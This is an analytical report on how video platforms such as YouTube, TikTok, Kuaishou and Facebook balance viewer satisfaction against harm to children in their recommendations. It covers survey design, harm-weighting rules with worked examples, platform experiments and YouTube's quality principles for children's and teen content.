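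By that standard, the five stars on which YouTube bases "valued watchtime" are too many for a young child. Kuaishou's three answers might suit a nine-year-old, although to choose "uncertain" children have to judge how sure they are. Many of the studies in the review were about pain, and children may find it easier to say whether a cartoon was fun. But the design of a scale can also affect the result. In several studies, children reported more pain when the "no pain" end of the scale was a smiling face than when it was a neutral one.

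Young children also tend to agree with whatever an adult says to them. *Measuring kindergarteners’ motivational beliefs about writing* describes a survey with four possible answers in which at least a third of the children tended to agree with every statement, whether it was positive or negative. If a platform asked such children whether they liked a video, it could not tell whether a yes meant enjoyment or a habit of agreeing. *Five Degrees of Happiness* draws on work with more than 300 children. It questions whether even the usual rows of smiley faces let children judge their experiences, and proposes a redesigned scale.

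A better scale would not capture harm that comes later. EASQ's questions are deliberately about the present video. Its designers follow a theory that the best way to learn about an experience is to ask people during it, and they contrast this with asking about lasting interests or values. A child's answer of "satisfied" can be correct even if the child has a nightmare that night, copies a dangerous prank from the video the next day, or does not understand that the video is sexual. To report these harms, children would have to recognise them and trace them to a particular video, and the survey would have to be available at that point.

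Older children can give sincere and consistent ratings, but those ratings do not show that a recommendation suits their age. Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Is Not Enough*, trained eight recommendation methods on items that people had rated highly. They used a film dataset that included 222 users under 18 and an anime dataset that included about 6,500 users aged 13 to 17. By the standard measure of how well recommendations match preferences, the methods served these users reasonably well compared with adults.

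The researchers then compared the recommendations with age labels. Depending on the method, 42% to 45% of the films recommended to under-18s carried a label for older audiences, such as R. For anime the range was 32% to 48%. A typical 16-year-old received 11 unsuitable titles in a list of 25.

This is partly because teenagers had already watched and liked mature titles. But one common method, which recommends what similar users liked, gave them a larger share of R-rated items than they had watched before. The anime data also included 174 users under 18 with no history of mature titles. The same method recommended at least one such title to all of them, and on average 26% of their recommendations were R-rated.

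Ungruh and colleagues acknowledge that age labels are a crude proxy because they don't account for culture or for what upsets a particular child. Many parents would let a 16-year-old watch some R-rated films. The recommendation methods had no information about age or suitability, which a commercial platform might use. The study covers teenagers choosing films and anime, not small children watching short videos, so its percentages do not apply to YouTube or Kuaishou. It does show that a recommender can score well on preference while much of what it recommends to children is labelled for older viewers, and that an evaluation based only on preference would not reveal this.

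## Platform experiments that add harm to the ranking

Viewers can be satisfied with a harmful video, so a platform that wants its ranking to reflect safety needs an estimate of harm and a rule for combining it with predicted satisfaction. TikTok, YouTube and Facebook have tested such rules on their users. The published results suggest that using harm estimates can reduce exposure to unwanted material, often with little loss of viewing, but almost none of the results cover harm to children.

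### Weights, limits and exclusion

A platform can use a harm classifier's estimate in three ways. It can multiply the estimate by a weight and subtract the result from a video's ranking score. It can exclude any video whose estimate is above a set limit, however high its other scores. Or it can leave a whole class of videos, such as sexual ones, out of its recommendations.

Suppose Video A has a predicted satisfaction of 0.90 and an estimated 0.20 probability of being harmful, while Video B has a predicted satisfaction of 0.80 and an estimated 0.02 probability of being harmful.

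| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction alone | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| Satisfaction − 0.5 × harm | 0.80 | 0.79 | A |
| Satisfaction − 1 × harm | 0.70 | 0.78 | B |
| Satisfaction − 1 × harm, with A's satisfaction at 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.78 | A |
| Harm limit of 0.05 | excluded | 0.80 | B |

The weight on harm determines how much extra satisfaction a video needs to offset its extra harm. Video A offers 0.10 more satisfaction than B and 0.18 more harm, so B ranks first only if the weight exceeds 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. If A's satisfaction rises to 0.99, perhaps because its creator has added better jokes, the weight has to exceed 1.06 to keep B first, even though A is no safer than before. Satisfaction in this example cannot exceed 1, so a weight of 1.12 would keep B ahead however much A's satisfaction rose. No fixed weight could guarantee this if the ranking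 used watch time instead, because watch time has no such upper limit.

A recommender can also promote videos by adding to their scores. In the field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), the recommender added a fixed bonus to the scores of short videos reminding people to sleep. It did this late at night, for users who had not yet seen a reminder. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it, because the reminder still had to outscore other videos. Similarly, a penalty for harm makes a video less likely to appear but does not rule it out.

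The harm limit of 0.05 excludes A in every row, whatever its satisfaction. But a limit excludes a video with a harm of 0.051 and doesn't penalize a nearly identical one with 0.049. It also permits some harm, since a child who watched 20 videos just under the limit would see about one harmful video on average. A platform can reduce both problems by combining the limit with a weight on harm below it.

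A limit on predicted harm can fail if the classifier is wrong. If the classifier puts A's harm at 0.04 instead of 0.20, A passes the limit and ranks first on satisfaction. The weighted score also ranks A first, with 0.86 against 0.78 for B at a weight of 1. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) addresses this problem with a statistical method called conformal risk control. Roughly, the method takes a sample of recommendations that people are known to have wanted or not wanted, and tightens the limit until unwanted items fall to a chosen level. In tests it met or beat every target. However, strict targets could leave too few acceptable replacements to fill the list, and the guarantee weakens if new items differ from those in the sample.

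Exclusion suits harms that no amount of satisfaction should offset, such as the sexualisation of children. The platform can remove the videos before ranking, so later changes to the ranking formula cannot bring them back. It still needs a classifier to identify them, and when such videos are rare, most of those it excludes can be harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 videos are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The platform would exclude 90 harmful videos and 999 harmless ones, whose creators would lose views and income.

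### TikTok's survey about inappropriate videos

Yu and colleagues describe a weighted correction at TikTok. Besides asking viewers whether they liked a video, TikTok asks some of them whether it is suitable for the platform. Anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" sees a second page asking why. The options include sexually suggestive, violent, hateful or disgusting, but also spammy or uninteresting.

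A model called USM predicts the chance that each viewer would choose each answer. TikTok adds these predictions, each multiplied by a weight, to its usual scores for likes, follows and other behaviour. A negative weight on "sexually suggestive" ranks a video lower for people who would probably object to it. Yu and colleagues do not publish the weights.

They do report several A/B tests and the effect of the launched model:

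| Change | Answers calling a video sexual | Answers calling a video inappropriate | Dislikes | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions to the neural network | −0.70% | −0.58% | −0.81% | not given |
| Correction for response bias | −1.44% | −3.53% | not given | not given |
| Launched model | not given | −2.06% | −2.57% | −1.75% |

When the engineers also corrected the measurement for response bias, answers calling a video sexual fell by 3.9% instead of 1.44%. These are small relative changes. If 2% of answers had called a video inappropriate, a cut of 3.53% would bring the figure to about 1.93%. The additions to the network raised long-term retention by 0.01%, so there was no sign that they hurt the business.

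As with Kuaishou's EASQ, survey answers were used for both training and evaluation, so the falls in dislikes and reports are better evidence than the survey results. Viewers can use those buttons on any video without receiving a survey. None of the results separate younger users from older ones, but the "only for 18+" answer is promising for child safety because it lets an adult who is happy with a video say that children should not see it.

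The study also gives an idea of how far a harm classifier can err. Among the quarter of users least likely to answer surveys, the model's average predicted chance that they would call a video sexual was 74% below the observed rate, and still 46% below after the correction for response bias. If every prediction for these users were too low by the same proportion, a 5% limit would admit videos with up to a 19% chance of an objection before the correction and up to 9% after it. These figures are rough because so few users in this group answer surveys.

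### YouTube's classifiers and demotions

YouTube excluded videos that its classifiers flagged as racy or violent and, from 2016, videos flagged as showing minors in risky situations. It demoted others, including sensational tabloid videos, which it noticed on people's home pages in 2015.

Of these measures, the 2016 classifier deals most directly with children, but YouTube gives no figures for how many videos it caught or missed, or how much viewing it prevented. Toy Freaks was still one of the largest channels in 2017. The classifier may have missed its videos, YouTube may have defined risky situations too narrowly to include them, or followers may have kept watching without recommendations. As described, the classifier would not have covered the cartoons in the same scandal, which put child viewers at risk but showed no real children.

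The evidence on tabloid videos is better. YouTube measured the 0.5% gain in watch time over two and a half months. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier account of what appears to be the same test. It reports that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a group who kept the old system. The paper summarises a workshop with 18 participants, most from large platforms and universities.

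The result therefore depended on how long the test ran. Cunningham and colleagues say that platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test of that length would probably have shown YouTube only the initial decline. YouTube does not explain the recovery, but viewers who had been clicking on tabloid videos may have gradually found others they preferred.

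In 2019 YouTube extended demotion to borderline videos. Its examples were videos promoting a fake cure for a serious illness, claiming that the Earth is flat or making blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. YouTube said at the time that the change would affect less than 1% of the videos on the site and would begin with a very small set in the United States. The videos would remain available in search, and a channel's subscribers might still see them in their recommendations.

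Because of the demotion, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. That is a large effect on the viewing YouTube was trying to change, but total borderline viewing did not necessarily fall by 70%. If these recommendations had accounted for 30% of borderline viewing, the total would have fallen by 21%, provided that nobody found the same videos another way. By 2021 most views of borderline videos came from other sources, such as searches, links and subscriptions.

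The figure also depends on how well YouTube's classifier recognises borderline videos. If the classifier misses a video, YouTube keeps recommending it and presumably does not count its views as borderline, either before or after the change. YouTube could therefore report the same 70% fall whether the classifier found half of all borderline videos or nearly all of them. YouTube also describes no comparison group for this result, though it does for the result on tabloid videos.

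In 2021, YouTube aimed to keep views of borderline videos that came from recommendations below 0.5% of all views, which would still allow up to 5 million in every billion. The policy mainly targeted misinformation, so neither the goal nor the 70% fall shows how often children saw disturbing videos.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times report (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), described a series of internal Facebook experiments named "P(Bad for the World)", after the probability that users would consider a post bad for the world. Facebook found that demoting such posts more strongly could reduce visits.

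The company had asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached a large audience, which alarmed some employees. According to an internal analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the pattern was especially strong among the 1% to 2% of posts with the greatest reach.

Facebook's team then trained a model to predict these judgements and demoted the posts it identified. Objectionable posts became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", according to an internal summary, so the team tried a second version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce how often people visited or how long they spent there, and Facebook approved it.

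The worked example shows why a weaker penalty can have this effect. With a harm weight of 1, the safer video ranks first, but with a weight of 0.5, the more satisfying one does. A small penalty changes the order only when the harmful item's lead is narrow. Applying it to more items changes the order in more of these close cases, but it leaves the most popular harmful posts where they were.

Roose and colleagues do not say how many visits Facebook lost, how much exposure each version prevented or how long the tests ran. Readers therefore cannot tell how much safety the company gave up for each visit it kept, or whether visits would have recovered as YouTube's watch time did. A Facebook spokesman said the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had spoken to the newspaper had no authority over the decisions.

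The survey question was itself a proxy. Cunningham and colleagues report that former employees have claimed Facebook chose the "good for the world" wording because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. The workshop participants noted that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial demotion. That may be a practical way to win support for a safety measure, but the answers are then not independent evidence that the measure is right. Asking whether something is good for the world is also a poor way to find out whether a cartoon would frighten a small child.

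Facebook could change such weights quickly. Days after the American election in November 2020, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to increase the weight on a news-publisher quality score that usually had little effect on the ranking. Large mainstream publishers became more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees asked to keep the change, but an executive said it was always meant to be temporary.

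### When safety and business goals conflict

Whether a platform loses anything by being safer depends first on whether harmful material attracts more engagement. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that, on average, people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. YouTube says it has not seen evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average than others, and points out that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than videos that say the Earth is round.

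Both companies may be right about their own platforms, since posts that provoke an argument can spread on Facebook in a way that a long video cannot. But YouTube's comparison of views is weak evidence, because demotion itself reduces views. Cunningham and colleagues warn against a similar mistake. When a ranking already accounts for quality, the low-quality items people still see tend to be unusually engaging, so comparing only displayed items can misrepresent the whole catalogue. Many of the workshop's participants had nevertheless found that higher quality went with lower engagement, particularly for political and health content.

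Ranking for quality can reduce engagement at first but increase it later. Facebook gave a randomly chosen group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms, which mostly affected its demotion of clickbait and of sites crammed with ads. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users and were more active by most measures. After two years, they were less active than other users. Clickbait and ad-filled sites annoy people who fall for them, so it makes sense that adults eventually lost interest, but a small child who enjoys a disturbing cartoon may never lose interest in it.

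Other harmful material is too rare for its removal to affect the business much. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users each. In the first, Nextdoor hid comments only after somebody had reported them, and views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. In the second, software scored posts and comments for toxicity as soon as people wrote them. Nextdoor applied a harm limit by hiding everything that scored 0.70 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

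Neither trial showed a significant change in how often people visited, how much they read or how many advertisements they saw. But in the second trial's comparison group, only about one post view in 1,700 was of an offensive post, so the filter removed very little of what people read. Despite its size, the second trial could reliably detect a change in visits only if it was at least about 7% of the average (0.02 standard deviations), because visits varied so widely among users. It would probably have missed a change of 0.5%, like the one in YouTube's watch time.

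People in the trials also wrote as much offensive material as before. Grüning and Katsaros suggest this is because Nextdoor did not tell people that it had hidden their posts. On a video platform, creators who earn money from views would notice losing viewers even without a message, so exclusion might discourage them more. They might also change their videos to evade the classifier.

Safety can also benefit a platform through advertising and reputation. YouTube loses advertising revenue on borderline videos, and it argues that they also create distrust among the public, the press and policymakers. It concludes that "Responsibility is good for business". The 2017 scandal supports this view because advertisers withdrew, but they did so only after journalists had exposed the videos. By then, the channels had brought YouTube billions of views.

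The two goals are therefore most likely to align when viewers dislike the harmful material they see or when advertisers know about it, and most likely to conflict when a video pleases its viewer and nobody else notices. This can easily happen when an unsupervised young child watches disturbing videos.

Average results can hide such a conflict. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. They cite a 2021 study of a change to YouTube's recommender designed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it. Measuring the effect on children separately would be more informative than a site-wide average, but a platform would need to know which viewers are children.

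### What current systems optimise

Three recent papers show how engineers now balance several goals, and none names child safety among them. Wu and colleagues describe how YouTube's Learned Ranking Function handles secondary objectives. YouTube occasionally moves a random candidate to the top of the list and records what the viewer does. The software uses these records to measure how closely the ranking score correlates with each secondary objective. It then looks for weights that keep each correlation above a set minimum while changing the ranking for satisfaction as little as possible.

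A floor of this kind applies to the system as a whole, not to each video. Suppose YouTube required the average harm across recommendations to be at most 0.05. It could meet that requirement by showing Video A (harm 0.20) one time in six and Video B (harm 0.02) the rest of the time. If the 0.05 limit applied to each video, YouTube could never show A. The random promotions are another reason to exclude dangerous videos before ranking, since any left among the candidates could reach the top by chance.

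*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranking model built on a language model that takes as input a written summary of what a member has watched. Netflix makes its corrections during training, by weighting each past choice according to how valuable it considers that choice. A choice counts for more if it tends to bring members back or leads them to explore the catalogue. Other weights balance films, series, games and live events. In a four-week A/B test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the model improved the company's main measure by 0.006%.

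The paper mentions reducing the weight of "undesirable behaviors" but describes no measure of harm. This omission is less worrying at Netflix than it would be at YouTube, because Netflix chooses the titles in its catalogue and the model can recommend only those. On a platform where anybody can upload a video, reducing the weight of harmful choices would be a weak safeguard by itself, because giving a choice a weight of zero stops the model from learning to repeat it but does not directly teach the model to avoid similar videos.

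A system at Kuaishou goes further and generates the videos it recommends. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, tested it on advertisements. Their training method treats clicks, purchases and other feedback as the main objective, and video quality as a constraint:

reward = feedback − λ × max(0, τ − quality)

The minimum quality is τ, and λ sets how heavily a video is penalized for falling below it. A video that meets the minimum gets no penalty. The software adjusts λ during training in response to how far videos fall short. A second penalty of the same form covers how well the video matches the viewer's interests. In A/B tests, the system raised advertising revenue by 1.87% over Kuaishou's strongest existing recommender, though about half of that gain came from a better way of representing videos rather than from generating them.

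Quality in this constraint means attractive pictures, well-matched sound and effective subtitles and effects, not safety. Cheng and colleagues also had AI models grade the finished videos out of 100. The rubric awards points for a strong opening, suitable music, good effects and a close match between words and pictures, but has no criterion for harm. Like YouTube's 2017 guidelines, it would let a disturbing video with excellent editing score highly. The paper does not describe a separate check for harm, though Kuaishou may check its advertisements elsewhere.

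The same formula could protect children if harm replaced quality. With a penalty of λ × max(0, harm − 0.05) and λ at 1, Video A would score 0.75 and Video B would score 0.80. But if A's satisfaction rose to 0.99, it would score 0.84 and rank first again. Raising λ to 2 would lower A's score to 0.69. The constraint is therefore a penalty on harm above a threshold, and it becomes a true limit only if the platform refuses to recommend any video that crosses the threshold.

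### A proposal to check safety first

In *SafeScreen*, Zhao, Gadiputi and Yuan (2026) propose reversing the usual order by establishing whether a video is safe for a particular person before considering whether to show it. They designed the system for vulnerable viewers and tested it for people with dementia. They point out that a video about hospitals might comfort a former nurse with dementia but distress a child recovering from surgery.

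The system starts with a request and a profile of the viewer, including anything known to upset them. If the request seems risky, it asks a carer for permission. It finds three to five videos and writes five or six questions about them, such as whether a video contains sudden loud noises. One AI model examines the pictures and sound and answers the questions, citing times in the video as evidence, and another decides whether the video passes. The viewer sees the first video that passes every check, even if a later one would be more enjoyable. If none passes, the system shows nothing and explains why.

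Zhao and colleagues tested the system with 30 invented patient profiles and 90 requests. It examined an average of 1.35 videos for simpler requests and 2.05 for risky ones. Its choice differed from YouTube's top search result in about 80% of cases when the first video passed and 93% when it examined more. An AI judge gave it 4.26 out of 5 for checking the relevant risks, and two researchers with knowledge of dementia care gave it 4.5 on a sample of 18 cases.

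These results show that the system's questions are sensible, but not that it keeps people safe. A system that picked videos at random would also differ from YouTube most of the time. The researchers did not measure how many unsuitable videos the system let through, and the results include no responses from real patients. The system also examined only the first five minutes of each video, so it could miss imitation cartoons that begin innocently and turn violent later.

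Examining each video in this way takes far more computing than reading a stored score, so it is hard to do for every recommendation on a large platform. It may be more practical for a young child's account, where the parent wants only a few suitable videos. Zhao and colleagues leave tests with children to future work, but they give the example of a child with separation anxiety. Before showing that child a video about families, the system would check whether anyone in it is left alone or separated from their parents.

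## YouTube's quality rules for children and teenagers since 2019

YouTube has tried to correct its treatment of children's videos partly by redefining quality. The new definition fixes most of the faults in the 2017 rubric. The evidence on its effects is weaker, because YouTube itself published the main result and measured views of good videos, not exposure to harmful ones.

### The 2019 change to family recommendations

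In early July 2019, YouTube changed its software to favour "quality family content", without telling creators. A Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2019) described sudden swings in the audiences of preschool channels. One creator posted a chart showing that views had fallen by 98% in three days. Nathan Laud, the animator behind the song channel Tiny Tunes, lost about 80% of his daily views, mostly because YouTube's recommendations sent him fewer viewers. The audience for Woolly and Tig, a live-action series about a girl and her toy, grew by 156% over 30 days.

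YouTube confirmed the change but did not define quality. It pointed to a guideline that advised makers of family videos to avoid repetitive clips and "mindless, addictive content", but a spokeswoman said the guideline did not determine which videos YouTube recommended, removed or allowed to carry advertising. Creators therefore could not read the criteria that were reducing their audience. When Laud asked what had happened, YouTube's support staff replied that they had found no problem with his channel and that "Everything is working as intended."

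Secrecy stops creators from gaming the criteria, but it also stops honest creators from improving their videos and outsiders from checking whether the ranking demotes cruelty, dullness or something else. YouTube may not have had a settled definition to publish. Fortune (2019) had reported in April that the company was working on a measure called "quality watch time" and had not yet decided how it would work. YouTube was also under pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, over its collection of children's data.

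Some of the changes in traffic were ones a parent might want. PBS Kids gained views, while two of the nursery-rhyme channels that Bridle had named in 2017 lost more than 25% of theirs in a month. But Melissa Hunter, who runs a network of family channels, noticed a surge in garish nursery-rhyme videos with captions in Arabic or Korean. Heather Kirkorian, a professor of early-childhood development, watched videos from two of the channels that made these videos and found them harmless but badly suited to how toddlers learn, with rapid speech, loud music and a lot of on-screen text. YouTube said the surge was unrelated to its change, and the head of Social Blade, which supplied some of the traffic figures, warned that views rise and fall for many reasons.

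Kirkorian also found the hits "Baby Shark" and "Lucas the Spider" on the YouTube Kids home screen. She called them wholesome rather than educational, and thought people were using "educational" to mean "non-harmful". A ranking needs to distinguish the two, because a cartoon that teaches nothing can be gentle or can be frightening enough to give a child nightmares.

### The principles of 2021

In 2021 YouTube published quality principles for children's and family videos, developed with specialists in child development. According to YouTube's *Best practices for kids & family content*, a good video is "age-appropriate, enriching, engaging, and inspiring". It might encourage children to look after themselves and others, make them curious, exercise their imagination, teach them to cope with everyday experiences such as a visit to the dentist, or show them how other people live.

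YouTube also lists six kinds of low-quality video:

- heavily promotional videos, such as those that mainly show off toys;
- videos that encourage bad behaviour, such as bullying or unsafe pranks;
- deceptively educational videos, which promise to teach colours or numbers and don't;
- videos that are hard to follow, often because somebody mass-produced them;
- sensational or misleading videos, including those with titles stuffed with keywords;
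- videos that put characters children love into inappropriate or risky situations.

YouTube recommends high-quality videos more and low-quality ones less. It also uses its quality principles to choose what to include in YouTube Kids and, since November 2021, to decide which children's videos can earn money. Low-quality videos may carry few or no ads, and a channel that focuses on them may lose its place in the YouTube Partner Program, which shares revenue with creators.

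The differences from the 2017 rubric are large:

| | 2017 rubric | Principles since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of quality | Effort or skill | Benefit to the child |
| Editing and sound | Any editing or sound mixing earned credit | No credit for polish; jumbled plots and unclear audio count against a video |
| Disturbing material | No effect on the quality score | Dangerous behaviour, bullying and bizarre content lower quality |
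| Familiar characters | No penalty reported | Inappropriate or risky situations lower quality |
| Titles | No penalty reported | Keyword stuffing and false promises of teaching lower quality |
| Brand and merchandise | Counted as evidence of expertise | Heavy promotion lowers quality |

The last three rows of low-quality features resemble what journalists had found in 2017. The imitation in which a dentist tortures Peppa Pig could have scored as well as the real cartoon under the old rubric, but under the new one it clearly counts as strange use of a children's character. Toy Freaks, with its pranks on two small girls, would probably count as encouraging bad behaviour. An online shop helped a disturbing video earn the highest rating in 2017, but would now be a reason for suspicion.

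None of the six low-quality categories explicitly covers violence, sex or fear. A frightening cartoon with original characters and a clear plot would fail the general requirement to be age-appropriate and might count as "bizarre", but it doesn't clearly fit any category. YouTube's Community Guidelines cover the worst material, and YouTube describes its list as incomplete, so a reviewer could still give such a cartoon a low rating. The list also has no direct equivalent of the 2019 guideline's warning against addictive videos.

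The payment rules and the promise of more recommendations apply to videos classified as "made for kids". Children also watch videos outside that category, and YouTube staff privately acknowledged in 2019 that older children tend to leave the Kids app for the main site. The principles also don't settle how to score a video with both good and bad features, such as a science lesson that is also a long advertisement for a toy. YouTube tells creators that nuance and context matter, which is reasonable but leaves the decision to whoever applies the rubric. In December 2017, YouTube gave raters a sensible question about children's safety, but the accompanying examples were so odd that one rater ignored them. Good public principles can fail in the same way if the instructions for applying them are poor.

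### The 45% increase in high-quality viewing

YouTube's *Enabling a high quality kids experience & helping kids creators thrive* reports that viewing of content reflecting the company's high-quality principles has risen by over 45% in the YouTube Kids app. This one figure is YouTube's main evidence that the principles work. According to a YouTube guide for creators, the figure dates from September 2023 and covers the period since the principles launched in 2021.

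The figure is good evidence that the company can direct children's viewing when it chooses to, since a rise of this size would be surprising if the principles had affected neither recommendations nor what the app included. But YouTube gives no comparison group, so the figure does not show how much of the rise the principles caused. The app might also have gained users over those two years, or children might have spent longer on it.

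Suppose, with invented numbers, that children watched 100 million hours in 2021, 40 million of them high quality. A 45% rise brings the high-quality hours to 58 million. If total viewing stayed at 100 million hours, other viewing fell by 30%, from 60 million hours to 42 million. If total viewing also grew by 45%, the high-quality share stayed at 40% and other viewing rose by 27 million hours. YouTube's figure is consistent with both cases, and publishing the high-quality share alongside total viewing would show which one occurred.

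YouTube also chose the measure, and its ranking system promotes the videos that the measure counts. Promoting videos usually increases viewing whether or not they are good, so the figure cannot show whether YouTube defines high quality well. Any mistake in how YouTube identifies high quality affects both the recommendations and the result. If its model wrongly approved a polished but cruel cartoon, for example, each extra view would count towards the 45%.

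The figure doesn't measure harm either. Most children's videos are neither excellent nor disturbing, so high-quality videos could replace only mediocre ones while children watched just as many disturbing ones as before. YouTube could check this by running an A/B test with and without the principles and having people who did not design the rubric review a sample of what each group of children watched. The outside experts YouTube quotes are less independent than those reviewers would be. Jessica Piotrowski, who praises the company in the guide, sits on YouTube's Youth and Families Advisory Committee, and Anne Collier, who praises the principles, helped write them.

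A later figure might not be comparable, because YouTube has revised the principles. The original list of good qualities included "interaction with real-world issues" and "diversity, equity, and inclusion". The current page has "life skills and experiences" and "shows them the world" instead. Much of the content is probably the same, but even a small change in a definition can change a total when children watch the same videos as before.

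### How creators responded

YouTube also points to creators who changed their videos. The best known is Ryan's World, which began as a toy review channel called Ryan ToysReview. Its producer Shion Kaji, whose son stars in the videos, says the family shifted towards science experiments, imaginative sketches and learning activities partly because of the principles. The channel's audience kept growing, to more than 33 million subscribers. TotoyKids moved to original animation with proper stories, worked with UNICEF and won international awards. Other creators made smaller changes, such as showing healthy food instead of junk food.

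These cases are the positive counterpart of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, because a score that rewards something children benefit from can lead creators to make better videos. Under the 2021 principles, a toy reviewer has a reason to explain how a volcano works. Such a change also fits the payment rules, where YouTube now uses unboxing videos as its example of overly promotional content.

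Smaller changes, such as swapping crisps for carrots, are harder to interpret. They may set a good example, but they can also be an easy way to satisfy a reviewer without changing the rest of the video. YouTube selected the examples and does not report how many creators improved, how many made cosmetic changes and how many gave up. Laud, who said he aimed to educate, lost most of his audience in 2019 without learning which part of his work to change.

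### Teenagers and repeated recommendations

YouTube extended the approach to teenagers on 14 January 2026, according to Android Authority (2026). It wrote the new principles with its advisory committee and the Center for Scholars & Storytellers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and had support from the American Psychological Association and others. In YouTube's *Best practices for teen content*, high-quality videos include those that teach life skills, deepen an interest, give credible information about mental health or are simply fun. The low-quality themes are narrow body ideals, dangerous acts, bullying and hate, obsession with wealth, and aggressive behaviour.

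YouTube ranks good videos higher in teenagers' recommendations, and gives those from Khan Academy, CrashCourse and TED-Ed as examples. The scores therefore affect teenagers and adults differently. For example, a 14-year-old receives fewer videos about getting rich quickly, while an adult can still receive them as often as before. This fixes a weakness of a single quality score that is the same for every viewer, but it depends on YouTube knowing which viewers are teenagers.

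YouTube limits repeated recommendations of videos with low-quality themes instead of excluding them. An earlier YouTube guide, *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and tweens*, explains that teenagers are more likely than adults to think badly of themselves after seeing repeated messages about ideal standards, so a video that is innocuous when seen once can become a problem with repetition. The guide named three types of video: those that compare physical features and idealise some of them, those that idealise particular fitness levels or body weights, and those that show social aggression, such as intimidation without physical contact. YouTube already barred minors from watching certain videos about eating disorders and physical fights.

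A score for a single video can't measure the harm of watching many similar ones. Suppose a platform excludes videos with an estimated harm above 0.05, and each of 20 videos praising thin bodies has an estimated harm of 0.02. All of them pass, and if a girl has watched several already, a ranking based on her past choices may fill her feed with the rest. A rule that allowed at most two such videos in any 20 would prevent this and still let her see some. The system would have to count what it had already recommended, and engineers would have to decide which videos belong to the same topic, because a fitness video that never mentions weight may carry the same message as one that does.

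YouTube has not stated how many repetitions it allows, and its January announcement reported no results. YouTube also gave parents a control that limits how long a teenager can scroll through Shorts, its feed of short videos, and promised to let them set the limit to zero soon. A time limit is cruder than a quality score, but it does not depend on judging videos correctly.

### Mass-produced AI videos

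The 2021 principles already listed mass production as a common cause of hard-to-follow videos. Generative AI made such videos much cheaper to produce, and people began to call them "AI slop". In January 2026 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made reducing low-quality AI videos a priority for the year. *YouTube says battling ‘AI slop’ is a top priority* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that parents and specialists were worried about the growing number of AI videos for children on both YouTube and YouTube Kids, and about designs meant to keep children hooked.

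That month 16 of the largest AI channels, with about 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views in total, disappeared or lost most of their videos. IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?* counted 11 terminated channels and five emptied of videos, though many reports said YouTube had terminated all 16. TechYes (2026), in a copy of a report by The Verge, quoted YouTube as saying it had terminated "several" for spam, and noted that the owners of some others had deleted, renamed or hidden them.

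The action was only loosely connected with children's safety. One channel made videos based on the cartoon *Dragon Ball*, and another made religious quizzes. YouTube's stated reason was spam, which concerns how a channel operates rather than how its videos affect viewers. Enforcement also looked uneven, as Digital Camera World's *YouTube gets tough on "AI slop"* found that Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian AI channel with 2 billion views, still had over 400 videos online.

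In March YouTube began asking some viewers "Does this feel like AI slop?", with five possible answers from "not at all" to "extremely". The Daily Dot's *YouTube's new prompt asking "does this feel like AI slop?" raises questions* (2026) reported suspicions, so far unproven, that Google would use the answers to train its own video generators to look less artificial. Whatever Google does with the answers, the question is a poor proxy. It asks for an impression of how a video was made, which viewers can get wrong and a four-year-old could not give. Viewers might rate a human-made slideshow with a flat voice as slop, but not a skilfully generated cartoon in which a kitten is tormented.

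### The July 2026 payment rules

In July YouTube published a fuller account of which channels cannot earn money, effective 16 July. It divided what it had called "inauthentic" content into generic or repetitive videos, "unsatisfying or off-putting" videos, and AI characters that pose as experts on subjects such as health or law. A spokesperson told Tubefilter that this was "not a new policy" and that the rules had not changed.

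The wording changed in ways that could affect decisions. In June, YouTube told creators that they could earn money if the average viewer could clearly tell one of their videos from the next. In July, it dropped that assurance and asked that each video "deliver creative, educational, or other value". A reviewer can check fairly easily whether two videos differ, but whether a video has value is much more a matter of opinion. The new standard is closer to what parents care about, but it is harder for two reviewers to apply consistently.

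The addition most relevant to children is that YouTube will not pay for videos that repeatedly use themes such as violence or loss "without building a cohesive narrative", or for series that keep showing animals in exaggerated distress. These examples would cover many of the clips that string together one shock after another. But a cruel cartoon with a well-constructed plot would not fit the first example, because storytelling skill would count in its favour, much as animation skill did in 2017. If the cartoon is "made for kids", the separate principles for children's videos still apply and could disqualify it.

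Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said in TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) that viewers find manipulative videos off-putting and may not return to the channel or even to YouTube. This gives YouTube a commercial reason to act against such videos, but that reason doesn't apply when small children enjoy them and come back.

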